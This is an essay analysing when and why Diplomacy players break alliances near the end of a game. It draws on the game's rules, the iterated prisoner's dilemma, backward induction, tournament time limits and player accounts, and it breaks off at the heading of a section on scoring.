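# Endgame betrayal in Diplomacy: how a shrinking future changes the value of a promise

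## The game, its promises and the shadow of the future

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer devised it in 1954 and put it on sale in 1959. Players spend most of a session talking. They form alliances, plan joint attacks and divide territory they have not yet taken, and then each writes orders in secret. The game has no dice, and chance only decides who gets which country.

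All pieces in Diplomacy are equally strong, so a player needs more pieces than an opponent at the point of attack to push them back. Early in the game, some of those pieces usually have to belong to another player, so players ordinarily advance through alliances. But only one player can win outright, and the rules don't enforce promises. Breaking an alliance tends to become more advantageous as the game nears its end or as one player nears an outright win. At least three things could explain this. The betrayer has little time left to suffer the consequences, the game has a single winner, and players who don't expect to meet again have no lasting reputation to protect. These conditions tend to occur together in real games, so they are easy to confuse.

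### Orders, support and promises

Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the sixth edition of the official rulebook, gives each player one of seven Great Powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Thirty-four of the map's provinces are supply centres, each of which supports one army or fleet for the power that holds it. Russia starts with four centres and the other powers with three each, which leaves twelve unowned. Once the players have taken those twelve, normally within the first few moves, a power can gain a centre only by taking it from another power.

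A game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn. Each turn begins with negotiation, which lasts half an hour on the first turn and a quarter of an hour on every later one. Players may talk privately in twos and threes, lie, eavesdrop, spread rumours or sign documents, but agreements, even written ones, "do not bind a player to anything he or she may say". Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules*, a short version for newcomers, caution that a player who lies all the time will eventually run out of willing allies, and no power can eliminate another by itself at the start.

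After negotiating, all the players write orders for their units and reveal them simultaneously, so a player learns whether an ally kept a promise only when it is too late to change the orders. In one of the rulebook's examples, Russia tells Germany that the Russian army in Prussia will move out, but orders it to hold. Germany has ordered an army from Berlin to Prussia and a fleet from Kiel to Berlin. Because the Russian army is still in Prussia, neither German unit moves.

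Allies mostly trade support. A unit alone has a strength of one and cannot dislodge another unit, because equal forces stand each other off. A unit next to the target province can give up its own move to add its strength to another unit's attack. If a French army in Marseilles attacks Burgundy with the support of a second French army in Gascony, it attacks with a strength of two and drives out an unsupported German army. The supporting unit can also belong to another player, in which case the attacker relies on that player's promise to give the support.

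Two details of the support rule make an ally dangerous as well as useful. First, a support order has to match the supported move exactly. If an army in Bohemia supports an army in Munich on its way to Silesia, and the Munich army goes to Tyrolia instead, the support fails. So allies who want to attack together must tell each other beforehand which units will go where, and each then knows which of the other's provinces will be empty. Second, an attack on a supporting unit generally cuts its support even if the attack fails, so an ally who turns can ruin a joint offensive with one unit. The main exception is an attack from the province the support is aimed at, which cuts the support only if it dislodges the supporting unit.

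The season of an attack also matters because centres change hands only after the Fall turn. Each power then disbands or builds units to match its new total, and players may not negotiate while they do this. A surprise attack in Spring gives the victim a turn to retake the lost ground before it counts. If the attack comes in Fall, the victim loses the centre, and often a unit with it, before writing another full set of orders.

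### How a game ends

A player who holds 18 of the 34 centres after a Fall turn wins outright, which is called a solo. Because 18 is a bare majority, only one player can reach it. In the fifth edition of the rules, Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the only other ending was a draw, which the players had to agree to and which everyone still on the board shared equally. The 2023 edition keeps both endings and also lets players agree in advance to stop after a particular turn, such as Fall 1907, or after a set number of hours, such as four or eight. The player with the most centres then wins, even with far fewer than 18, and tied players share the victory. Organisers may also convert results into points, in which case the value of a draw or a good second place depends on the scoring rule.

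The added endings make a large difference to the value of a promise. Under the 2008 rules, nobody knows at the start when the last turn will come. With a limit of Fall 1907, everyone can count fourteen rounds of orders from the start and see the last one approaching. A limit in hours gives a similar but less precise warning.

Many games without a fixed limit stop because neither side can get any further. In *The Gamer's Guide To Diplomacy*, Walker defines a stalemate line as a line of units that no combination of enemy attacks can dislodge. It has at most 17 units and covers at most 17 centres, with at least one centre for each unit so that the defenders can stay supplied. Conrad von Metzke discovered a position in 1966 that needs only 10 units to hold 15 centres across Turkey, the Balkans, Austria and Italy. A defence that covers fewer than 17 centres does not by itself rule out a solo,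 because the attackers may hold 18 or more between them. Whether one of them reaches 18 depends on how they have divided the centres.

Walker describes a case in which that division decides the outcome. Two southern powers, say Italy and Turkey, hold 15 centres each. England holds the last four and has three fleets left, in and around the Mid-Atlantic, which keep the southern fleets in the Mediterranean. Neither southern power can break through, so neither can reach 18 centres except by attacking the other. The best thing England can do is point this out to both of them.

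In Diplomacy, a stab is a surprise attack on an ally or any other deliberate breach of an agreement with one. *Stabbing Made Easy*, Beyerlein's essay of advice for players, uses the word more narrowly, for an attack so overwhelming that it wins the game outright or leaves the victim unable to offer serious opposition. Beyerlein recommends a stab when it wins at once, or in the opening, when it can quickly cripple a neighbour. In the middle of the game, Beyerlein advises against a stab that would gain only two or three centres, because the stabber also loses the use of the ally's position against everyone else. *To Stab or Not To Stab?*, another article for players, similarly concludes that a stab should do as much damage as possible. Both articles offer practical advice and do not measure how people play. Still, their advice counts against the idea that betrayal depends only on how late it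 is in the game, because a stab in the first years can be sound if it leaves nobody able to hit back.

The word "endgame" refers to the position more than to the date. A strategy lecture on the website Playdiplomacy applies it to the period when one power is close to 18 centres, or when a power or alliance is close to a stalemate line. A game can leave the endgame if somebody breaches the line or the leading alliance breaks up. It can also skip the endgame almost entirely if one partner in a dominant alliance stabs the other and takes the solo.

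### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model for working out how much value a promise loses as the future shrinks. Two players separately and simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) used the following payoffs in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, with the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
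|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3, R = 3 | S = 0, T = 5 |
| **Defect** | T = 5, S = 0 | P = 1, P = 1 |

The letters stand for the temptation to defect (T), the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the punishment for mutual defection (P) and the sucker's payoff (S). A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S and R is also greater than the average of T and S, so that players do better by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. A player always gets more by defecting, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect for this reason, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have had by cooperating.

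A shared border in Diplomacy can closely resemble this. Suppose France and Germany agree to keep out of Burgundy, which lies between them. If both keep the agreement, each can send its armies to another front and expand there. If Germany moves into Burgundy while the French armies are away, Paris and Marseilles are open to attack. If each expects the other to break the agreement and keeps its armies at home, both are safe but neither expands.

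In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, neither player has a reason to cooperate. Axelrod asked what changes when the same two players may meet again. A choice made today can then influence what the other player does tomorrow, which Axelrod described as the future casting a shadow back on the present. The length of that shadow is w, the weight of the next move relative to the current one. It is below 1 because people care less about later rewards and because the players may never meet again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that the mathematics is nearly the same under either interpretation. The second is the natural one for Diplomacy, because the result at the end is what counts. There, w is the continuation probability, the chance that two players will deal with each other for at least one more turn.

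Now suppose that your partner follows the rule that Axelrod calls permanent retaliation, and cooperates until you defect once, then defects for ever. If you always cooperate, you expect R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). If you defect now, you get T once and P on every later turn, or T + wP/(1 − w). (After that first defection you may as well go on defecting, since your partner will.) Cooperation is at least as good when

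R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) and collecting the terms in w gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With Axelrod's payoffs, this threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half, where the cooperator and the defector both expect 6 points. At w = 0.9, the cooperator expects 30 points and the defector 14. At w = 0.3, the cooperator expects 4.3 and the defector 5.4, so the threat no longer deters defection.

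The same condition has a form that is easier to carry over to the board:

T − R ≤ [w/(1 − w)] × (R − P).

The left side is what a player gains this turn by betraying. On the right, R − P is what the betrayer loses on each later turn, and w/(1 − w) is the expected number of later turns. That number is nine at w = 0.9 and one at w = 0.5. A promise can therefore hold as long as the gain from breaking it is no larger than the loss per turn multiplied by the expected number of turns left.

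The threshold of one half applies to a partner who never forgives a defection. Tit for tat, the rule that won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating, collecting 5 and 0 in turn, and steady cooperation does at least as well only if w is at least two thirds. Cooperation therefore needs a longer future when retaliation is milder. Later research has made specialists more sceptical of tit for tat's success, which depended partly on how the tournaments were set up, but the two-thirds threshold follows from the payoffs and does not depend on the tournament results.

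A long future does not guarantee cooperation. If each player expects the other to defect on every turn, defecting is the best reply for both, however large w is. The condition shows when keeping a promise can be rational for a selfish player whose partner would punish a breach. It also assumes that nobody knows which turn will be the last. If the players knew, they would have no reason to cooperate on that turn, and therefore none on the turn before it, and so on back to the first.

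### Where Diplomacy departs from the model

Diplomacy satisfies several assumptions of Axelrod's model. Players cannot make enforceable commitments or be sure what another player will do on a given move. But Axelrod also assumed that players cannot eliminate each other or change each other's payoffs, and Diplomacy players do both throughout the game.

The payoffs T, R and P change as the position changes each turn. Two allies at opposite ends of the map can hardly hurt each other in 1902, but by 1906 they may share a long border with half the centres lightly guarded. The temptation can rise sharply in a single turn without any change in the time left. Axelrod's notes list extensions still to be examined, including stakes that vary from move to move and interactions whose length depends on how the players are doing.

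A stab can also cripple the victim's power to retaliate. The model assumes that the victim can always retaliate at full strength, but a Diplomacy player who loses three centres also loses three units and has only the rest to retaliate with. If the stabber can expect 2.5 points a turn afterwards instead of 1, the continuation probability w needed to deter the stab rises from 0.5 to 0.8, or from one expected further turn to four. If the stabber can expect 3 or more, the threat of retaliation cannot deter the stab at any value of w below 1. Axelrod remarks that it may be unwise to exploit a partner who cannot hit back, since a ruined partner stops being a source of profit. This matters less in Diplomacy, because the stabber takes over the victim's centres, but it still matters while the stabber needs an ally against the other players.

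Diplomacy also has a single winner. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can keep collecting 3 points indefinitely, and neither one's total limits the other's. Two allies in Diplomacy can both grow only while there is someone else to take centres from, and they cannot both reach 18. The stab that takes the eighteenth centre is a special case because it ends the game, so nobody can retaliate, even if the calendar would have allowed ten more years of play.

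These departures support different explanations of late betrayal, and people who have thought about the game hold roughly three views. The first is that a foreseeable end makes promises worthless, because players need later turns to carry out a threat of retaliation. The second attributes betrayal to the game having a single winner, and holds that players betray when a solo victory comes within reach, whether early or late. The third is that promises are worth keeping until very late, because a player needs allies for nearly the whole game and the other players can punish a traitor even when the victim cannot.

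## The view that a foreseeable end makes promises worthless

If the players have agreed to stop after Fall 1907, a player who takes an ally's centre on that turn keeps it, because the ally has no later turn in which to retaliate. Those who think that time itself drives betrayal argue that this last turn undermines every earlier promise as well, including the ones made in Spring 1901.

### From the last turn back to the first

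Game theorists call the argument backward induction. They work out the best choice in the last round, use that answer to work out the round before it, and so on back to the first. Suppose France and Germany agree to leave Burgundy empty, and Axelrod's payoffs apply on each of the fourteen turns up to Fall 1907.

On turn 14 there are no later turns to consider. If Germany keeps the agreement, France gets 5 points instead of 3 by breaking it. If Germany breaks it, France gets 1 point instead of 0 by breaking it too. Germany faces the same payoffs, so both break the agreement and get 1 point each.

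On turn 13, both players already know they will break the agreement on turn 14. Germany will do so whatever France does now, so it can neither reward France for keeping the agreement nor threaten to punish France for breaking it. Each player will get 1 point on turn 14 regardless, and adding 1 to every payoff does not change which choice is better, so both break the agreement on turn 13 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, with 2 points added to every payoff on turn 12 and 13 points added on turn 1. Both players therefore break the agreement on every turn and finish with 14 points each, when they could have had 42 each by keeping it.

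*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves the same result for a game in which a donor can give up some payoff to help somebody else. If everyone will defect from the next turn onwards, helping today cannot improve the donor's later prospects, so only today's loss matters. For the payoffs used here, *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) gives defection in every round as the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning a pair of plans that neither player could gain by abandoning at any point in the game, even one that play never reaches. Lengthening the game from fourteen turns to a hundred does not change the result, because the same reasoning still works backwards from the last turn.

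The argument holds only if both players know which turn is the last, each expects the other to follow the reasoning all the way back, and the last turn leaves them nothing to threaten each other with. Benoît and Krishna (1998) show in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* that cooperation can survive a fixed ending if a single round has several equilibria, some better for the players than others. The players can then agree to finish on a good one and threaten to finish on a bad one if someone cheats. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) describes another remedy, in which players put down deposits they can lose by cheating.

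Diplomacy's rules don't let players put down a deposit on a promise, but players have improvised ways to do it. The essay *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory* describes two friends who also held land and money in a medieval role-playing game. They swore an oath in that game to stay allied in Diplomacy or forfeit their lands and titles. The friend playing Britain could then occupy Brest, a French city the other held, to fool Germany into thinking they were at war.

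Backward induction also assumes that players can treat the last turn differently from the others. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, considers players who must follow the same rule on every turn. Cooperation can then survive a game of H turns if (H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R). With Axelrod's payoffs, three turns are enough. Intuitively, a player who betrays on a turn picked blindly has, on average, (H − 1)/2 turns left in which to suffer for it. Diplomacy players, however, know what year it is, so they can time a betrayal to leave fewer turns for retaliation.

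### Rosen's model of a single turn

The last turn of a Diplomacy game usually involves more than two players. Rosen's *Diplomacy and Game Theory* models one turn among three equally placed players, A, B and C. Each can hold, attack both others, or side with one by attacking the third and supporting the partner's attack on that player. An attack is worth 1 point, plus 2 if it has support, minus 1 if the target attacks back. The attacker gains these points and the target loses them, so the three players' scores always add up to zero.

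Suppose A and B agree to attack C together, while C attacks both of them. If A and B keep the agreement, each makes a supported attack on C, who is attacking back, which is worth 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. C's attacks have no support and meet counterattacks, so they are worth nothing. A and B get 2 each and C gets −4.

If B double-crosses A by attacking both A and C, B still takes 2 points from C because A is still supporting B against C. B also takes 1 from A, who is not attacking B. A's attack on C has lost its support and is worth 1 − 1 = 0. The result under the stated rule is −1 for A, 3 for B and −2 for C. Rosen at one point gives 0, 3 and −3 for this case, but later gives the correct scores for the same orders. If A and B both attack everyone, each attack meets a counterattack and nobody gains anything.

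With C attacking both, the payoffs to A and B are therefore as follows, with A's first.

| | B keeps the agreement | B attacks both |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A attacks both** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. Attacking both opponents is the best choice whatever they do. Attacking someone takes a point from them if they aren't attacking you, and saves you a point by weakening their attack if they are. Supporting a partner earns the supporter nothing on that turn, so a selfish player has no reason to do it if no later turn is coming and nobody is about to win outright.

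Of the three points B gains from the double-cross, two come from C and depend on the support that A is still giving in good faith. Only one comes from A's own territory. C also loses less when B turns on A, so C has an interest in encouraging it. Equal positions are rare on a real board, as Rosen acknowledges, and the point values are arbitrary. But the model includes a feature particular to Diplomacy, that a traitor can use an ally's help on the same turn as the betrayal.

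Rosen does not think whole games work like this. They typically last 8 to 20 game years, or 16 to 40 turns, and over that time players can escape the dilemma "at least temporarily" by returning favours.

### When nobody knows which turn is last

Backward induction starts from a known last turn, so it cannot begin if there is always some chance of another. Even when the length of the game is fixed, the argument depends on what the players know about it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports prisoner's dilemmas of exactly 15 rounds, played by language models that did not know when the game would end. The first version of the paper compared their choices with the prediction of defection in every round. The second version withdrew the comparison because the prediction only applies to players who know which round is last.

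When the end of the game is uncertain, a stab is worthwhile if its immediate gain exceeds the loss per later turn multiplied by the expected number of further turns as allies. That number is w/(1 − w) if the continuation probability w stays constant. In Rosen's model, a stab gains 3 − 2 = 1 point immediately and loses 2 − 0 = 2 points in each later turn without the alliance.

| Continuation probability | Expected further turns | Expected loss from a stab | Does a gain of 1 point justify it? |
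|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 18 | No |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Yes |

A promise holds only while the gain from breaking it is smaller than the expected loss. At a continuation probability of 0.9, an ally could leave open a gain of 17 points and still be safe. At 0.5, a gain of 3 points is enough to make betrayal worthwhile, and at 0.25, even Rosen's ordinary double-cross is worthwhile. A gain of 1 point breaks even at a probability of one third, when the expected number of further turns is one half. That expected number falls quickly even when the probability is high, from nine turns at 0.9 to four at 0.8.

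This calculation counts only the turns two players will spend as allies, which can run out well before the game ends. *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory* describes a game on a larger variant map in which the author, playing Italy, joined Turkey against Austria. Several years later, when Austria was no longer a threat, Turkey attacked and took half of Italy's empire. The author thinks this was partly a response to Italy's earlier seizure of Yemen, which they had agreed would go to Turkey. But the alliance had also lost its purpose, so Turkey had less to lose by ending it, even with plenty of the game left.

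### When the chance of another turn falls

The chance of another turn is unlikely to stay constant throughout a game. Suppose it is 0.9 after turn 1 and drops by 0.1 each turn until it reaches 0.1, where it stays, so no turn is certain to be the last. If p(t) is the chance of another turn after turn t, and E(t) is the expected number of further turns, then E(t) = p(t) × (1 + E(t+1)). Each value depends on the next turn's value, so the table is easiest to fill in from the bottom.

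| Turn | Chance of another turn | Expected further turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.66 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 9 onwards | 0.1 | 0.11 |

Rosen's double-cross is worthwhile once this number is below 0.5, which first happens on turn 7. Players who look no further would keep their promises for six turns and break them on the seventh. On turn 6, however, both can see turn 7 coming. A player who stabs on turn 6 gives up 0.55 expected turns, but the two would have spent those turns fighting each other anyway, so the stab loses nothing and gains a point. Promises therefore fail on turn 6, and the same reasoning then applies to turn 5. Each further step that players think ahead moves the stab one turn earlier, and with unlimited foresight the alliance never begins.

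Benoît and Krishna give an example in which the outcome depends on the payoffs as much as on time. The continuation probability starts near 1 and falls towards 0.5 without ever reaching it, so the expected number of further turns falls towards one. Two players get 2 each per turn for cooperating and 0 each if both defect. If a lone defector gets 5, a player who betrays gains 3 immediately but loses 2 in each later turn, so keeping a promise is worthwhile only if the player expects at least 1.5 further turns. The expected number eventually drops below 1.5, and cooperation unravels back to the first turn, however slowly the probability falls. If a lone defector gets 4, keeping the promise is worthwhile with only one expected further turn. The expected number always stays slightly above one, so the players can cooperate for as long as the game lasts.

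*Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons* (Bernheim and Dasgupta, 1995), the original work on this problem, lets the continuation probability approach zero. Cooperation can still survive if the players choose from a continuous range of actions and the probability doesn't fall too fast. Even a tenfold drop every turn is slow enough. A continuous range lets players entrust each other with less and less as the future shrinks, so the temptation to betray shrinks too. Diplomacy orders are not continuous, but allies can do something similar by leaving one centre unguarded instead of four. This stops working when even a single centre is too tempting.

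Unravelling also depends on both players foreseeing the same end. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, studies two partners who each know their own leaving date but not the other's, and whose relationship ends when either leaves. If the two dates are independent, a player with two turns left still has a reason to cooperate on the first, because the partner probably expects to stay longer and will cooperate on the next turn only if neither has defected on this one. This works if the chance that the partner is staying longer, multiplied by the value of the partner's cooperation, is at least what the player gives up by cooperating now. If both leave on the same date and both know it, cooperation unravels completely. If the dates are only likely to coincide, Salmi shows that the partners can still cooperate for most of a long relationship, with each starting to defect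 at random as the end approaches.

A Diplomacy player who secretly has a train to catch is in a similar position, and may benefit from keeping an alliance until the last turn before leaving. If everyone knows about the train, the allies have reason to attack first. In *Time Flies*, Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris suggest that players might also cooperate in a game of fixed length if they lose track of how much time has passed, though not against an opponent who knows exactly. Diplomacy players are unlikely to lose track of the game year, but if the game has a limit in hours, they may be unsure how many turns remain.

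### Games with and without a fixed end

Postal and email games have no time limit and continue until somebody wins or the players agree to a draw (Birsan, 2004, *Tournament Diplomacy Player Guide*). If remaining time is what matters, the year alone should make little difference in these games, and two allies with plenty left to conquer should be as reliable in 1910 as in 1904. Stabs should become more common when the game seems about to end, such as when players seriously discuss a draw.

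Tournament games usually have a limit, and Birsan lists 1907, 1909 and 1911 as the common final years. Tournament players form alliances like everyone else, although backward induction, taken strictly, predicts that nobody in these games will cooperate. In laboratories, too, people still cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). A weaker version of the argument, in which players look only a few turns ahead, is more plausible. It predicts that stabs will cluster near the announced end, that some will be for gains too small to justify one at other times, and that stabbing will start sooner in shorter games.

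Experienced players describe all three. Norman writes in *Variable Length Tournament Diplomacy* that last-turn stabs are common in games with a fixed end, and that players try to gain an extra centre or two by breaking alliances they would otherwise have needed. In Birsan's experience, players become far more cutthroat in the last two years than they would if the end were unknown. Birsan also finds that conflict more often begins in 1901 when the limit is short, for example with England moving into the Channel or France into Burgundy. A player on the website webDiplomacy describes a deadlocked game with a fixed finish in which the others refused a draw because each still hoped to grab a centre or two at the end and win.

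These are players' impressions, and nobody counted the stabs. The scoring could also explain some of the late stabs. Birsan's *Milan Top Board Final Move* describes the final of a 2006 tournament in Milan just before its last turn. Each player's score was their centre count in 1905, plus their count in 1906, plus four times their count in 1907. A centre was therefore worth four times as much at the end as a year earlier, which is a reason to attack late even without any fear of retaliation. Austria had promised to support both a Russian attack from Berlin on Kiel and a French attack from Kiel on Berlin. But France, the leader, had stabbed a different power in each of four consecutive years, so betrayal had begun well before the final turn. England was promising to let Russia have Norway, partly to reward Russia for earlier help. If England meant it, Russia would never have a chance to return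 the favour.

Organisers have tried to hide the end, with mixed results. Norman describes tournaments that took the scores from a year or two before the announced finish, but this stopped working when players caught on. Others drew the final year at random from a list and announced it only when play reached it. Players still grabbed centres in the last turns, especially if the draw picked a late year. In theory, this happens because a late draw lets players work out when the game will end. If the list runs from 1907 to 1911, a player who gets through 1910 without an announcement knows that 1911 is the last year, and backward induction can start from there.

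The same problem affects the final round of the 2025 world championship under the North American Diplomacy Federation's *World DipCon @Whipping 2025 Rules* (2024). The round ends between 1:30 and 3:30 p.m., at a time only the tournament directors know. Suppose a turn takes 20 minutes and the round is equally likely to end at any moment in that window. Players still at the board at 1:30 can expect about three more turns. At 2:30 they can expect one and a half, and at 3:10 only half a turn, which is the break-even point for Rosen's double-cross. A hidden deadline may therefore delay the point at which promises fail, but players still know the latest possible finish. The first three rounds are essentially untimed, but they do not provide a useful comparison because the final round also carries a 50 per cent bonus for the leading players.

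Norman proposes to let the position on the board decide when the game ends. A game would end when all the survivors agreed to a draw, or when one player held more centres than anybody else, held more than in the previous year, and reached a required total that falls from 18 in 1904 to 5 from 1913 onwards. Norman expects that when one player gets close to this total, the others will stop worrying about their own gains and concentrate on stopping the leader.

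## The view that the single winner makes betrayal pay

Norman's proposal would let the leader's centre count decide when a game ends. People who blame late betrayal on the fact that only one player can win outright think this count already matters more than the year. In their view, players break an alliance when a chance at a solo win becomes worth more than the share of a draw they would get by staying loyal.

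### Weighing a solo against a draw

Suppose that a solo is worth 1 point, a three-way draw is worth a third of a point to each survivor, and a loss is worth nothing. A player who keeps faith can expect the draw. A player who stabs has a chance s of winning outright and a chance d of ending up in a three-way draw anyway, and otherwise loses. The stab is therefore worth s + d/3, which is more than 1/3 when

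s > (1 − d)/3.

The percentages in the following table are invented, but they show how the same player might reason at two different sizes.

| Centres held | Chance of a solo after a stab | Chance of a draw after a stab | Value of the stab | Value of keeping faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 30% | 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 40% | 30% | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.33 |

The player should keep the promise at 8 centres and break it at 15. If the chance of a draw after a betrayal stays at 30 per cent, betrayal becomes the better choice once the chance of a solo win passes about 23 per cent.

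On this view, the date matters only through its effect on those chances. A short future makes the stab less attractive to a player with 8 centres, because capturing another ten takes several years. The argument from a foreseeable end implies that a short future makes the stab more attractive.

The number of centres a player holds is only a rough guide to their chance of a solo. James (2021), in *Winning Diplomacy*, describes a band of provinces without centres that runs from Livonia in the north-east to Piedmont, then across the sea towards Tunis. Each side has 17 centres, and most stalemate lines form along the band. A player who conquers one whole side therefore still needs a centre from the other. James thinks France may have a better chance with 10 centres including Tunis than with 12 and no foothold across the line, because opponents start working to stop a player who reaches double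 figures.

The table also leaves out the option of stabbing later. Suppose the player with 8 centres has an even chance of growing to 15 within the alliance, and will otherwise get the three-way draw. Waiting is then worth half of 0.50 plus half of 0.33, or about 0.42. An immediate stab would need a solo chance of about 32 per cent to match that, instead of 23. A player can therefore have a good reason to keep a promise now while planning to break it later.

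### Waiting until 18 centres are within reach

Goff, in *Stabbing*, analyses a real position from Spring 1907 in which England and France are allied against Russia and Austria. Goff finds an attack on France that would almost certainly win England three centres by the end of the year, but would not play it. England could expect to finish with 13 to 16 centres, with the rest out of reach behind a stalemate line that it needs French help to break. If England stays loyal until the line gives way, it could later need only two more centres and have five to choose from, and Goff would stab France then.

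In a game called Wave, Pat Brennan waited in this way. Brennan took over Germany when it had four centres left and two earlier players had resigned. Germany was secure by the end of 1906, and the next year Brennan allied firmly with England. England sent its forces west to fight France, which left its centres in and around Scandinavia unguarded. Brennan could have attacked them on any turn for about three years.

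In 1909 Germany had 11 centres, and Brennan considered a stab in the Fall, but it would have won one centre at most. A longer campaign would bring the total to 14 with Scandinavia, then to 17 with Vienna, Trieste and Serbia. That was one short of a win, so Brennan put the attack off until Paris was within reach too. Meanwhile Brennan told England and Turkey that the goal was a three-way draw. England had long worried about a German fleet in the North Sea, and Brennan offered a plan for 1910 in which English units would destroy it. The plan also kept two English units too far away to protect Scandinavia.

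In Spring 1910 Germany went from 12 centres to positions in 18, taking three from England around Scandinavia, then Paris, Serbia and Trieste. In the Fall, France helped Germany take Brest from England, partly as revenge on England for letting the solo happen. Germany also took Venice and finished with 20 centres.

Wave is a single game, and a winner may remember a plan as tidier than it was. Brennan decided to go through with the stab only a day beforehand. The timing still fits a count of centres much better than a count of turns, because Brennan could have hurt England for years. England would also have been much safer once the German fleet was gone, so Brennan's chance was about to pass even though the game was not about to end. However, Brennan did not save every betrayal for the solo. Earlier in the game, Germany and Turkey had stabbed Italy together, and Germany gained Budapest.

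Other players who often win outright also advise planning backwards from 18 centres. They list the centres they will need, take the difficult ones first, and ask how much longer they need each ally. One of them thought a well-placed player can be unstoppable at 14 centres, before the others see any need to unite. That player also thought a neighbour's weakness mattered more at the start of the game than later.

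Solo attempts would come late even if players ignored the calendar, because an empire takes time to build. James puts a typical solo at 10 to 12 game years. Stabs that cluster in the later years would therefore fit both explanations. Telling the explanations apart would require comparing players in similar positions at different dates, or players in different positions at the same date.

### Striking first

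An ally can make the same calculation. In the earlier example of the player with 8 centres, a stab is worth 0.25 and a draw 0.33, but the draw is only available if the ally also stays loyal. If the ally attacks first with probability p, and being attacked first means losing, then loyalty is worth (1 − p)/3. This is less than 0.25 when p is greater than one quarter, so the player should then stab even if they would prefer the draw.

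Fear can push p past that point even if neither side wants to attack. Suppose France thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Germany is treacherous, which is too low to justify attacking. But France also thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a loyal Germany would attack out of fear of France. The total risk is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28 per cent, and France should attack. If Germany can follow this reasoning, it has more reason to be afraid. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational players' fear of each other's fear could multiply a small initial risk in this way.

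Hurst, in *Preventing the Stab!*, describes how the spiral can begin by accident. Postal players often stopped writing to an ally they were about to stab, some because they disliked lying and others to save on postage. An ally who stopped writing only out of complacency therefore looked like a traitor, and the partner might decide to stab first. Hurst recommends constant reassurance, garrisons at home and roughly equal growth.

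Equal growth matters because a pre-emptive stab is most tempting to the smaller partner. Suppose one ally has 14 centres and the other has 8. If the larger one reaches 15, it should stab according to the table, leaving the smaller one with little more than a 30 per cent chance of a third of a point, worth 0.10. The smaller ally's own stab is worth 0.25, so it should turn on the leader before the leader is ready, even if it would have been loyal to an equal partner. If the leader foresees this, it has a reason to attack at 13, and so on. The reasoning resembles unravelling from a known last turn, except that the players count back from a number of centres.

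James advises players who want to win to grow faster than their ally and avoid detailed agreements on protection against a stab, which is the reverse of Hurst's advice. Hurst's measures make the alliance safer by keeping both partners away from the point where betrayal benefits them, but this also keeps them away from a solo win.

### Closing ranks against a leader

A leader close to 18 centres has the opposite effect on everyone else. The others all get nothing if the leader wins, so taking a centre from a fellow defender is worthless if it lets the leader win.

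In his 1974 essay *Objectives Other Than Winning*, Calhamer describes a postal game that had reached 17–11–6. The player with 11 centres could have made sure of second place by giving one to the leader, but cared only about wins and draws. The player with 6 would have been content with second place, but could get it only by attacking the player with 11, and the leader would then have won at once. The two joined forces and held out for a three-way draw.

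The leader's strength made the promise between them more reliable, and would have even on an announced last turn. If only the remaining time mattered, their promises would have been as weak as anyone else's.

The defenders may not act on their common interest. They have often been fighting each other all game, so their units are positioned against each other, and each has to let a recent enemy's armies stand next to its own centres. Calhamer observed that some still attack each other while holding the line, and that they almost always unite too late.

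James examined about 130 solos in games with negotiation on webDiplomacy between 2019 and 2021. Nearly 80 per cent ended with at least four players left, and nearly half with five or more. Hardly any came from a stab between the last two survivors. James concludes that larger groups of opponents find it harder to coordinate, and advises would-be winners to keep distant rivals alive. But the sample contains only solos. Working out how much each extra opponent improves the leader's chances would also require knowing how many games with three, four or five survivors ended in draws.

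The leader can also try to split the defenders by pointing to what will happen after they stop the win. Birsan, in *Whittling the Draw Size and the Win Only School*, imagines a position in which six powers hold 15, 10, 3, 3, 2 and 1 centres. The leader encourages the player with 10 centres to eliminate the small powers so that fewer players share the draw. The leader then tells the small powers, truthfully, that their big ally plans to eliminate them. A small power that believes this no longer expects a share of the draw, so it loses nothing by helping the leader win, and may enjoy the revenge.

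A small power is therefore safest while the leader is still dangerous. James advises players with one or two centres not to help too much in stopping a solo. As long as the large defenders need every unit to hold the line, they can't spare any to eliminate a weak partner.

### How scoring changes the last promise

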